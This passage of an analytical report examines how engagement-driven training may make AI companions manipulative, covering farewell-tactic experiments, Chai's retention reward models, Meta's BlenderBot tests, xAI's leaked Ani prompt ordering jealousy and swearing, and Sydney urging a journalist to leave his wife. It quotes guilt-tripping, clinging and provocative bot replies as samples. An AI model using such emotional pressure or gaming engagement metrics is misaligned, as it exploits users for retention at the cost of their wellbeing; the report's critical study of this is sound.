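| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 97.8 | 17.4 | 43.0 |
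| Coercive restraint: grabs the user's arm, "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63.3 | 16.1 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55.1 | 13.8 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43.1 | 10.5 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 41.7 | 9.9 | 70.0 |

All five tactics beat the control on messages, time and words, and the differences are too large to put down to chance.

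The paper reports that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×". The table supports this figure for only one tactic, the fear-of-missing-out reply, and one measure, the number of messages sent. People who received that reply sent 15.7 times as many messages as the control group (3.60 versus 0.23). The increase over the control is therefore 14.7 times the control figure, and the 14× is evidently this number rounded down. The paper's "6×" for words and "5×" for time are also increases over the control, of 6.0 and 5.1 times. People who received the plea not to leave sent about four times as many messages as the control group.

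The control group also sent very few messages, so a large multiple can still mean only a little chatting. The fear-of-missing-out reply, a curiosity hook, added 3.4 messages and 82 seconds. Those messages were just under five words each, compared with about ten for the other tactics, so the hook drew only slightly more words than the arm-grab. Its lead would therefore look much larger to a company that counted messages than to one that counted words.

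One weakness of the control reply is that it closes the conversation, whereas users have to answer the hook to find out what the "one more thing" is. An ordinary question, such as whether the user has plans for the evening, might also have drawn another message or two without any emotional pressure, but the experiment didn't include one. To isolate the effect of the emotion, researchers would need pairs of replies matched in length, vividness and content, with one calm and the other volatile. For example, a calm "Do you have to go?" could be paired with a wounded version of the same question.

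### Anger, curiosity and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how angry, guilty and curious they had felt when the reply arrived, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, they tested whether a tactic made people angrier and whether the angrier people then wrote more.

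Anger accounted for part of the extra messages and words under all five tactics but not for the extra time, which fits the researchers' prediction that its effect would be short-lived. Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect on all three measures. Under the plea not to leave, curiosity worked in the opposite direction, perhaps because a needy companion made people less interested in what it would write next. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

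A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives clearer evidence on enjoyment. It compared the hook with the control after five or fifteen minutes of chat. In the longer chats, the hook made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy continuing any more. Curiosity averaged 67.7 with the hook and 52.5 without it, while expected enjoyment averaged 56.8 out of 100 with the hook and 57.7 without it.

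But curiosity seems to explain only a small part of the hook's effect. The mediation analysis attributed 0.25 extra messages to curiosity in the longer chats and 0.30 in the shorter ones. In the first experiment, the hook had added 3.4 messages. If its effect was about as large the second time, as the statistics suggest, then curiosity as the questionnaire measured it accounts for less than a tenth of the effect. The questionnaire may have been a poor measure, since participants filled it in from memory after the conversation. Also, the researchers could assign the replies at random but not the emotions, so the estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else drove both a person's curiosity and their chatting.

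Politeness may account for some of the rest. Two of the researchers read 250 conversations from the first experiment, fifty for each tactic, all from people who wrote at least once more after the manipulative reply. About 75% of them restated that they were leaving, 43% answered politely, 31% showed curiosity and 15% reacted negatively. One person reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." The arm-grab got the most negative reactions, at 33%, but 44% of people still answered it politely. Politeness was not one of the four feelings in the questionnaire, so the mediation analysis could not detect its effect.

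Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people saying goodbye a second time. A metric based on message count would treat the second goodbye as a success for the bot, and so would a reward model trained to predict whether the user writes again. Optimizing for either could reinforce the replies that draw a second goodbye, even when users are only trying to leave politely.

The second experiment found no sign that the hook works better after fifteen minutes than after five. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that it doesn't depend on an existing relationship. The result is weaker evidence about pleading and guilt, since they tested only the hook, and neither five nor fifteen minutes is long enough to form much of an attachment. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might respond very differently to "I need you".

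### Short-run engagement against long-run retention

A company that gets more messages from a user tonight may lose that user next month. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app called Companiona. The user announced that they were leaving, and the companion replied with one of the five tactics or a flat "Okay. That's all for now." The readers then rated how likely they would be to quit the app, how likely to warn others about it, and whether the company deserved legal trouble.

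The arm-grab and the plea did badly on all of these measures. The arm-grab raised intent to quit from 45.6 in the control to 73.8, the plea raised it to 70.0, and pressure to respond raised it to 60.2. Premature exit and the hook had no detectable effect on intent to quit. The hook therefore gained the most messages and was among the least risky tactics, while the arm-grab gained the second most messages but raised intent to quit the most.

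Whether the arm-grab pays depends on how long the company waits before measuring. Suppose a user sends m messages a day and has a daily probability h of quitting for good, so that they stay for 1/h days on average. They will send m/h messages in all. If a tactic adds g messages a day but raises the quitting probability to h′, the total becomes (m + g)/h′. The tactic increases the total only if

h′/h < 1 + g/m

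For a user who sends 40 messages a day and says goodbye once, the arm-grab adds 1.36 messages, so the right-hand side is 1.034 and a rise of more than 3.4% in the rate of quitting would wipe out the gain. For example, if the daily probability of quitting went from 1% to 1.1%, the company would see 41.4 messages a day instead of 40, but the user's total would fall from 4,000 to about 3,760. The arm-grab would win a one-day A/B test but lose one that ran long enough. The hook adds 3.4 messages, which could offset a rise of about 8% in quitting, and the experiment gave no sign that it makes people want to quit.

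These figures are high estimates of the tactics' effect. They assume that people say goodbye in every session and that the extra messages keep coming every day, although users may learn to ignore the tactics. If people say goodbye in only 12% of sessions, as in the Flourish records, the hook adds about 0.4 messages per session. A company would need a large A/B test to detect an effect that small, but the biggest apps have enough users to run one.

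Stated intent to quit is also weak evidence that someone would quit. The participants read a single exchange with an imaginary companion they had no reason to stay with, and even after the neutral reply, their intent to quit was near the middle of the scale. The woman who left her Character.AI companion after it threatened suicide did what their answers would predict, but only company records or a long experiment could show how many attached users do the same.

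Some informal evidence suggests that people recognize this behavior and dislike it. After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, and others who had taken part called the bot "clingy" and "possessive". In an interview for Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas said that consumers who detect manipulation "might eventually turn from the app", but that people are not very good at detecting it in the hook. In the last experiment, however, readers rated all five tactics, including the hook, as more manipulative than the control. They noticed something about the hook but apparently didn't mind it enough to want to quit. According to the abstract for an April 2026 talk on *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity, so the hook may become less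 effective as users grow familiar with it.

A company that tunes its bot on the next message should therefore end up with more of all five tactics. If people act on the intentions they reported, a bot tuned on thirty-day retention should stop producing the arm-grabs and pleas but might keep the hooks. De Freitas similarly suggested in the Harvard Gazette that companies that earn money from engagement reconsider the tactics or use "only some of them". If a company followed that advice by writing hooks into its system prompt, an outside auditor would see the same pattern of replies as if the company had tuned on retention.

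### Do the apps favor the tactics that work best?

If companies had tuned their bots to get more messages after a goodbye, one might expect the most effective tactics to be the most common. The figures published by De Freitas and colleagues allow a rough test of this. They did not run it themselves, so the calculation and interpretation here are this report's own.

| Tactic | Messages gained over control | Rank by gain | Rank by frequency in the apps |
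|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | 3.37 | 1 | 4 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.36 | 2 | 5 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.23 | 3 | 3 |
| Premature exit | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.70 | 5 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse. With n items and a difference d between the two ranks of each item, it is

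ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank differences are −3, −3, 0, 3 and 3. Their squares sum to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. The most effective tactics tend to be the rarest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the apps were simply tuned to get more messages after a goodbye. Measuring the gain in seconds or words puts the tactics in the same order, so ρ is again −0.8.

With only five tactics, a random order would give a correlation of −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time (8 of the 120 possible orders). The result is some evidence against the simplest version of the optimization theory, but it doesn't show that the apps avoid effective tactics.

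A different metric would also give a different answer. Ranking the tactics from lowest to highest intent to quit and comparing that order with their frequency gives a correlation of 0.3. Tuning for retention should produce a positive correlation, but about a third of random orders would produce one at least this high. An auditor therefore can't use these data to distinguish a company that tunes for retention from one that doesn't tune at all.

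The measured gains may not apply to real users, either, because they come from strangers in a single paid session. If pleas work much better on people who are attached to their companions, emotional neglect could move from last place to first among real users, and its high frequency would then fit the tuning theory. The study tested only one line for each tactic. "I took a selfie today, do you want to see it?" is also classed as fear of missing out, but nobody measured how many extra messages it draws from users. The frequencies combine five companies that may have tuned their bots differently or not at all. PolyBuzz and Talkie supplied 62% of the manipulative replies, so the frequency ranking mostly reflects those two.

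The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline. Suppose that before any tuning, the same bots would have produced 120 premature-exit replies and 5 hooks in 1,000 goodbyes. The audit found 128 and 58. Hooks would then have become almost twelve times as common while premature exits hardly changed, as expected from tuning for messages, and hooks would still be the rarer of the two. But if the untuned bots would already have produced 58 hooks, tuning would not have changed that number. The audit's figures are the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to test the untuned bots on the same goodbyes to tell which is true.

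## Chai's reward model: a bot selected for keeping users talking

Chai Research, whose app Chai was in the farewell audit, has run its bot with and without a step that selects replies to keep users talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how that step worked and compares how long users stayed when they got the selected replies with how long other users stayed when they got the same bot without selection. The paper does not report what the bot wrote, so we can't tell from it whether the selected replies were more jealous or hostile than the rest. The model was very small by current standards, but few companies have described in such detail how they optimized a companion bot for retention.

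### How the company picked replies

Chai started from GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature. The researchers had found that training on ordinary conversations made the replies "bland and uninteresting", while fiction made them more captivating. Fiction contains many quarrels and jealous lovers, so this step could have made the bot more dramatic before Chai used any engagement data. Both groups of users got the fiction-trained bot, so comparing the groups can't show how the fiction affected it.

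Irvine and colleagues then needed to find out which replies people found engaging. Because paying raters would have been slow and expensive, they took labels from three user actions in the app: writing another message, pressing a "retry" button to get a different reply, and rating a reply from one to four stars.

For a conversation with N bot replies, the label y for reply number i is

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ N − K

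yᵢ = 0 if i > N − K

A reply counts as engaging (y = 1) if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 1, only the last reply gets a 0, because the user didn't answer it. With K = 2, the last two replies get a 0. The formula printed in the paper puts one reply in both groups, but the explanation of K = 1 makes the intended rule clear. For the retry label, y is 0 if the user asked for a new version of the reply and 1 otherwise. For the star label, y is 1 if the reply got at least a chosen number of stars.

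The length label counts against the bot whenever a conversation ends, even if the user left for an unrelated reason, such as dinner. People who didn't pay for Chai could send at most 70 messages a day, and the records show a spike in conversations that stopped at exactly that length. The last reply before the limit got a 0 regardless of its quality.

Irvine and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict the label from the reply and the recent conversation. Most of their reward models were versions of GPT-2, the smallest with 124 million parameters. The app used best-of-N sampling, so each time a user wrote, GPT-J generated four replies and the reward model picked one.

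### What happened to conversation length and retention

To test retention, Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users to the plain bot or to one of three versions with a reward model, and tracked them for thirty days. The table shows the changes relative to the plain bot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
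| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would have come back on day 30 anyway, a 30.3% increase brings that to about 13%.

The label that produced the longest conversations did the least for retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the second and third rows could be chance, but the gap between the first and third probably isn't. A company that counted only messages would have picked the version in the first row and kept fewer users.

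The paper's abstract says the method lengthened conversations "by up to 70%", but the largest increase given in the text is 54.3%, and part of that came from switching to a differently fine-tuned GPT-J. The largest increase from a reward model alone is 50.9%. In a separate test, drafting sixteen replies instead of four added 13.6%. Compounding the 50.9% and 13.6% increases gives about 71%, so the abstract's figure may combine them, but that is a guess. The paper also has "X%" placeholders where results should be, so its exact numbers deserve some caution.

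The averages leave out conversations longer than 100 messages, because a few very long ones would have outweighed the rest. Half of Chai's conversations ended within ten messages, but 1.2% ran past 500. The length results therefore provide little evidence about the people most absorbed in their companions, who may be the most likely to encounter a jealous one.

### How far selection can shift a bot's behavior

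Suppose 10% of the drafts are volatile, and that each draft is volatile or calm independently of the others. The share of volatile replies that reach the user then depends on how the reward model scores them:

| Score of volatile drafts | Formula for best-of-4 | Volatile replies sent |
|---|---|---|
| Always above calm drafts | 1 − (1 − 0.1)⁴ | 34.4% |
| No different from calm drafts | 0.1 | 10% |
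| Always below calm drafts | 0.1⁴ | 0.01% |

In the top row, the user gets a volatile reply if any of the four drafts is volatile, and in the bottom row only if all four are.

Best-of-4 can therefore make a behavior at most four times as common, though it can reduce one by a much larger factor. If the plain bot makes an accusation once in 1,000 replies, selection can raise that to at most about 4 in 1,000.

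The result also depends on the independence assumption. If the 10% comes from one conversation in ten where every draft is hostile, perhaps because the user picked a cruel character, then best-of-4 has no calm draft to choose in those conversations, so it doesn't change the rate.

A company can also train the bot directly on the reward model's scores with reinforcement learning. Companies usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because a bot that chases the score alone may end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. If π₀(y) is the original probability of reply y, r(y) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty, the best tradeoff between score and drift is

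π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If volatile replies score Δ higher than calm ones, training multiplies the odds of a volatile reply by exp(Δ/β). With Δ/β = 1, odds of 1 to 9 become about 2.7 to 9, so 10% becomes about 23%. With Δ/β = 2 it becomes 45%, and with Δ/β = −1 it falls to about 4%. There is no fourfold ceiling, and a company that repeats the process, each time measuring drift from the latest model instead of the original, can multiply the odds again.

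Best-of-4 and reinforcement learning also respond differently to small advantages. According to an undated blog post by Chai Research, a conversation had roughly eleven bot replies, so users answered about ten out of eleven, or 91%. Suppose an accusation raises the chance of an answer to 93%, and the reward model predicts this perfectly. Best-of-4 picks the highest-scoring draft, so it would always choose an accusation over drafts at 91%. Reinforcement learning takes account of the size of the gap. If the score is the predicted probability and β is 0.1, then Δ/β is 0.2, and the share of replies that are accusations would rise from 10% to about 12%.

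### Does counting replies reward provocation?

The case that a system like Chai's would select for drama runs as follows:

1. An angry reply from the user counts as a reply.
2. Provocation draws replies.
3. The underlying model can produce drama.
4. The reward model can recognize what draws replies.
5. So the system selects drama.

With K = 1, an angry reply counts, so a bot's insult gets a label of 1 even if the user writes "How dare you?" and closes the app. Irvine and colleagues found that K = 2 worked better. Under that rule, the insult gets a 0 unless the user sends a second message. A clingy farewell that only gets the user to say goodbye again also gets a 0 instead of a 1.

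The model could almost certainly produce drama, since Chai trained it on novels and let users write their own characters, but how often it did so is unknown. The company's sampling settings probably held the rate down. The model card for Chai Research's *gpt2_xl_retry_and_continue_12m_reward_model* shows that GPT-J chose each word only from the most likely options, which together made up 72.5% of the probability. Under that setting, the bot would almost never make an accusation unprompted, but it could easily continue a quarrel.

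It is less clear whether provocation draws replies. In the farewell experiment, anger accounted for some of the extra messages people sent, but the experiment tested only goodbyes. An insult in the middle of a pleasant chat might start a long argument or end the conversation. Chai could settle this for its own users, since its records contain millions of replies and the number of messages that followed each one, but it has not published such an analysis.

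The reward model clearly favored something that draws replies, or conversations would not have become longer. But the listed premises don't show that a dramatic draft would win. It would have to score higher than the other three drafts, not just draw more replies than silence or small talk. An ordinary question also draws replies. If one draft accuses the user of cheating and another asks how the job interview went, the question might well score higher.

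### A direct test on BlenderBot

Pang, Roller and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested the conclusion itself on a different bot in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). They trained several classifiers on 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, had sent to its users. Each classifier predicted a different kind of user response and was used in its own version of the bot, which drafted twenty replies and sent the one that scored highest. GPT-3.5 then judged 200 replies from each version.

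| The classifier picked replies likely to draw | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (plain bot, no classifier) | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting messages likely to get any reply, which is Chai's length label with K = 1, made the bot more controversial and more unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have been provoking users into responding once more. Selecting for joyful replies made the bot less controversial and friendlier.

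With 200 replies per version, the increases over the plain bot are not conclusive evidence that counting replies makes a bot more hostile than no selection. If the two versions were the same, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one in controversial replies about 6% of the time, and one as large as the gap in unfriendly replies about a quarter of the time. The evidence that the choice of label affects hostility is much stronger. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 24.5% and 8.5%, and it would produce a gap as large as the one between 12.5% and 6% only about 2% of the time.

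The effect is also small compared with what best-of-20 could have produced. If every draft had an independent 9% chance of being unfriendly and the classifier always scored unfriendly drafts highest, about 85% of the replies sent would have been unfriendly. The actual figure was 12.5%, so either the classifier only slightly favored unfriendly drafts, or most of them came from conversations in which the other drafts were unfriendly too. Questions and other requests for information increased more, by 15 percentage points, possibly because users are often more likely to reply to a question than to an insult.

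This is the closest published test of whether rewarding replies promotes conflict, although BlenderBot was not a romantic companion and expressing controversial opinions is different from expressing jealousy. The results suggest that rewarding replies modestly increases conflict, and that a company could avoid this by rewarding happy replies instead. Crowdworkers also preferred the version selected to elicit joyful replies over the plain bot, but had no preference between the plain bot and the version selected to elicit any reply.

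### Do retries and ratings push the other way?

An insulted Chai user could press "retry" to get a new reply instead of arguing. The blog post reports that users retried about 20% of replies, edited 3% and rated 1%. Retries are common enough to outweigh a small increase in how often users continue the conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that users continue after 91% of calm replies and retry 20% of them, but continue after 94% of accusations and retry 30% of them. A reward model trained only on whether users continue would score the accusation higher. If continuing and retrying are independent, a model trained on whether users continue without retrying would score the calm reply higher, at 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73 compared with 0.94 × 0.70 = 0.66 for the accusation.

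Chai's best retention came from that joint label, as one would expect if counting messages alone had rewarded some replies that annoyed people. But the retention figures don't show whether any such replies were hostile, repetitive or just confusing.

Retries don't always count against drama, either. Many people use Chai for role-play, and someone writing a stormy romance may retry a reply because it is too calm. An experiment in which the company trained the bot on users' edits suggests this happens. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) compares five versions of Chai's bot by thirty-day retention and by a safety score from a program that detects toxic language. The table shows four of them, with retention relative to the fifth, an older version that scored 50.5% for safety.

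| Version | Safety score | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| The same, plus user edits that passed a moderation filter | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| The same, plus all user edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The same, plus all user edits, with moderation while running | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Training on all the edits made the bot less safe, so users' edits had, on average, made its replies more toxic. That bot also retained more users than the one trained on the filtered edits. Lu and colleagues instead emphasize that adding moderation to the least safe version raised retention further. If both findings hold, many users wanted an edgier bot than Chai had given them, but they also stayed longer when the company blocked its worst replies.

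This is some evidence that a company doesn't have to tolerate abuse to keep users, though the paper gives no margins of error. We can't learn much from it about jealousy, because a toxicity detector would probably pass a line like "Why are you with him and not me?", so a company could moderate its bot this way and still end up with a possessive one.

Star ratings seem to be a weaker counterweight. Users gave four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated and one star to 1.6%. Reward models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, but the model that predicted four stars had no clear effect. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones. The stars would discourage jealous replies only if users rated those replies badly, and nobody has published the ratings by type of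 reply.

The K = 2 rule and the retry label might both have discouraged clinging, which would help explain Chai's low rate of manipulative goodbyes in the later farewell audit. But the users' characters, a newer model or a different goal might also explain the low rate, and the API that the auditors used may have skipped the selection step.

### What Chai has said since

In 2023 Chai's co-founders spoke to Vice about a Belgian man who had died by suicide after talking to a bot on the app. In a copy of the article kept by the AI Incident Database, one of them, Thomas Rialan, says it would be wrong to blame the makers of GPT-J, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. This is a rare acknowledgment that a company deliberately made its bot more emotional. If Chai wanted an emotional bot, some of the emotion was intended and not a side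 effect of the metric, which makes the question of cause more complicated. Rialan did not say how much came from the novels, the reward model or anything else, and "emotional" does not necessarily mean jealous.

*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (June 2023) promised safety training, moderation and regular audits. Chai has continued to describe retention as a goal. A 2025 press release carried by WFMJ, *CHAI AI the research lab has now trained a social LLM*, credits training on user preferences with "more engaging conversations and longer Day-30 retention". In late November 2026, Chai's news page *AI Post Training* still promoted a talk about the company's models with the description "optimizing for user retention".

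According to the same page, Chai now applies reinforcement learning to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. If the scores still come from user behavior, the preference is now trained into the model's weights, and the fourfold limit of best-of-4 no longer applies. But Chai has not published what the new scores measure, so the 2023 labels are only a guide to what that might be.

Other recent statements stress safety. In *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026), a July press release, Chai's chief executive, William Beauchamp, said that a new safety system should also protect users' long-term wellbeing. The release also says that Chai earns more than $100 million a year and aims to be "the most engaging social AI". It came out while Apple was reviewing the app for its store, and it doesn't say whether the safety system checks for jealousy or emotional pressure.

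### Meta's newer record

Meta has published a more recent and more detailed account of engagement optimization. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long A/B tests of the eight versions released after the July 2024 launch, seven increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much each active user interacted with them.

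Meta tried a label very similar to Chai's, whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, but Nie and colleagues found it unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Reward models trained on user behavior relied on shortcuts, such as scoring a reply by the kind of conversation it appeared in or by how satisfied the user already seemed. So Meta used the label only to help choose fine-tuning examples, and relied mainly on trained annotators who compared how engaging replies were.

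The shortcuts would do less damage in a system like Chai's. All four drafts follow the same conversation, so a bonus for a happy user or a romantic setting goes to each of them and doesn't affect which one the system picks. The bonus could change the choice if one draft introduced romance and the others did not.

Over the fifteen versions, the share of positive replies from Meta's bot rose from about 45% to 60%. Like the XiaoIce example, this shows that a company can optimize for engagement and get a more cheerful bot. It doesn't rule out volatility, since Meta did not report jealousy or hostility separately.

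In one of Meta's side experiments, researchers tried to reduce the number of emojis by hiding them from the reward model, so that it could no longer score a reply higher for having them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. Nie and colleagues conclude that the bot was copying emojis from earlier in the conversations and that training amplified the habit, though the reward model may also have favored the cheerful wording that tends to go with emojis. Quarrels could spread in the same way if the training conversations already contained them. An auditor who only checked whether the reward model favored quarrels might find no such preference and wrongly conclude that training was not responsible.

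### The released reward models

Chai's 2023 reward models give outside auditors an unusual opportunity. The company released them for noncommercial use, and their model card says they are "only trained based on user actions" and not optimized for harmfulness, truthfulness or helpfulness. The weights of one, ChaiML's *gpt2_large_retry_and_continue_12m_reward_model*, were still on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in September 2025.

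The training data is harder to get. Irvine and colleagues said they were releasing 50 million partial conversations, and the model card names the dataset, but its page is no longer easy to find. Hugging Face lists a much smaller dataset of 49,600 rows, Chai AI's *20231012_chai_prize_reward_model_data* (2023), but it comes from a later project and so can't replace the original.

There seems to be no published test of whether these reward models score hostile or jealous replies higher than calm ones. An auditor could easily run one by having a model score matched pairs of replies, or could rebuild most of the 2023 system. The paper links to a public version of GPT-J fine-tuned on literature, and the model card lists the settings that Chai used to draft replies. The auditor could use these to draft four replies to each message, select the one the reward model scores highest, and check whether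 the selected replies are volatile more often than randomly chosen drafts.

The released models predict the joint label, so the test would show what Chai rewarded based on message counts and retries together. To find out what Chai would have rewarded based on message counts alone, the auditor would need a model trained only on the length label, and training it would require the missing conversations.

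## Grok's Ani and Bing's Sydney: volatility by instruction and by accident

Chai's paper describes a selection step in detail but doesn't report the resulting messages. Two other bots sent messages that are well known, but little is known about any selection behind them. Ani, an anime-style girlfriend that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its chatbot Grok in July 2025, swore at a user who had told it he was married. Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot it built into its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. That chatbot urged a married journalist to leave his wife. xAI had instructed Ani to be jealous. Nobody outside Microsoft has found a similar instruction for Sydney, and Microsoft treated the outbursts as a fault.

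### The instructions behind Ani

*xAI Ani System Prompt*, an online copy of the instructions, makes Ani the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a committed, codependent relationship. The instructions include "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS. If you feel jealous you shout expletives!!!" They also require Ani to be possessive and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION".

At least one user experienced the behavior these lines describe. In *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, Conger (2025) interviewed a man named Carlos who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. He told the bot that he was married and wanted no more intimate conversations. "She just went berserk on me," he recalled. The bot swore at him and expressed jealousy, and reminding it that it was an AI companion made things worse.

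Even without any instruction, a model might react jealously to news of a wife, as the Character.AI companion may have done when its user mentioned a boyfriend. But Ani's prompt pairs jealousy with swearing, and Carlos got both. Confirming that the prompt was the cause would require deleting the jealousy lines, keeping the same Grok model and repeating the conversation. Nobody seems to have published that test. Even so, the instruction explains Carlos's quarrel much better than anything available explains the accounts Chen and Hiniker collected, where the prompts are unknown.

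Some of Ani's volatility may still be unplanned, because the prompt contradicts itself. One line has Ani respond to rudeness by being "cold and distant", with phrases such as "Damn, okay." Another has it shout expletives at anyone who is rude. Ani is also supposed to talk as if it had just met the user and to be in a committed relationship with him. A model that follows one line in one reply and a conflicting line in the next would swing between moods, though neither line includes an instruction to do so.

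### How the text came out

On July 14, 2025, the day of the launch, X user @techdevnotes posted what they said were Ani's instructions, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. Trade press quoted the post within days. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* repeated the words "codependent" and "always a little horny".

Better evidence came in August, when 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for Ani and several other characters. The OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) logged the episode as an AI hazard. In early 2026, the Washington Post obtained source code from the site and verified it. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, 2026) quotes lines that include the order to be extremely jealous.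 They match the online copy, including the missing apostrophe in "the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION".

The jealousy lines are therefore well authenticated. The authenticity of the rest of the long text, including the contradictory lines about rudeness, depends more on the copy. xAI did not respond when the New York Times asked about its companions, or when the Post sent detailed questions. Musk has said that the companions will strengthen people's real-world connections and raise the birth rate, which is hard to reconcile with a girlfriend character that swears when jealous.

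It isn't clear whether the prompt has changed. *Ani*, a later page by the original leaker, Tech Dev Notes, lists the trait "Subtly Overly Possessive" and has Ani "secretly" wanting to be the user's girlfriend. That could reflect a softer prompt or just a fan page's paraphrase, and the same page still describes Ani as extremely jealous. Testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), who posed as teenagers on Grok between November 2025 and January 2026, found that its companions were possessive and compared themselves with the user's real friends. Some of the behavior therefore continued after the leak, but the testers didn't have the prompt in use at the time.

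### Points for affection

Ani also came with a game. According to online guides that Conger cites, users earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams, and they unlock racier content at higher levels. Tech Dev Notes reports that the lingerie outfit unlocks at level 5. CyberLink, a software vendor, gives the most detailed figures in its *Complete Guide to Ani*: 1 point for a greeting, 5 to 10 for a mildly romantic compliment, and a deduction of 3 to 8 for rudeness. xAI hasn't confirmed these figures. The description of an "affection system" in Desmarais's *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend* came from Grok itself, and chatbots are often wrong about their own design.

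The online copy of the prompt doesn't mention points or levels, so a separate part of the app presumably keeps the score. The score can keep a user talking without making Ani's replies more jealous, so an auditor who found it would have found an engagement feature but not the cause of her temper. The score and the jealousy could still interact if rudeness loses points, because a user who swears back during a jealous scene would have to earn them again. None of the guides indicates that Ani's own jealousy lowers the score.

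### Why write a jealous girlfriend?

An instruction explains why Ani acted jealous, but not why xAI wrote or kept it. The writer may have liked the character type. Users immediately noticed that Ani looked like Misa Amane, an obsessive girlfriend in the anime *Death Note*. The writer may instead have expected jealousy to hold users' attention, or the company may have tried a calmer Ani and found that users left sooner.

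There is good evidence that xAI cared about engagement. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that in meeting after meeting Musk championed a new metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent conversing with Grok. The prompts for other companions are more explicit about engagement than Ani's. One calls for a connection that leaves users "breathless and wanting more right now", and another suggests a fun question or a random story "if the convo stalls". The prompt for a conspiracy theorist persona, which 404 Media published, includes "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate."

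Siddiqui and colleagues write that xAI deliberately told Ani to hook users and keep them chatting. But the lines they quote from Ani's prompt are about jealousy and sex, and the online copy contains no order to prolong the conversation. Their reading is plausible given the metric and the other prompts, but it is an inference about why someone wrote those lines.

The leaked instructions were public on launch day, so A/B tests on Ani's public users can't have produced them. But xAI could have tested drafts on staff or drawn on experience with Grok's older voice characters. It could also have measured engagement after the launch and kept the jealous prompt because the numbers were good. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) covers a report that puts sexual and other "not safe for work" uses at "well over half" of Grok's traffic. This gives xAI a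 reason to keep a sexual character, but it doesn't explain why the character is jealous.

The prompt was not the only influence on Ani. Former employees told the Post that xAI's human data team, which labels Grok's outputs to improve them, worked to train Grok on sexual conversations. One Ani user told Conger that he gave feedback in a private group chat with xAI employees. If users or labelers preferred dramatic replies, training could have reinforced the behavior already specified in the prompt.

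### Sydney's declarations and quarrels

The best-known conversation with Sydney lasted about two hours. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose asked the bot about its "shadow self", Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality. It later declared its love for him, insisted that he was unhappily married and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had invited dark confessions, but he hadn't prompted the romance. When he changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, the bot answered and then returned to declaring its love. He wrote that the exchange unsettled him so deeply that he couldn't sleep, GeekWire reported at the time.

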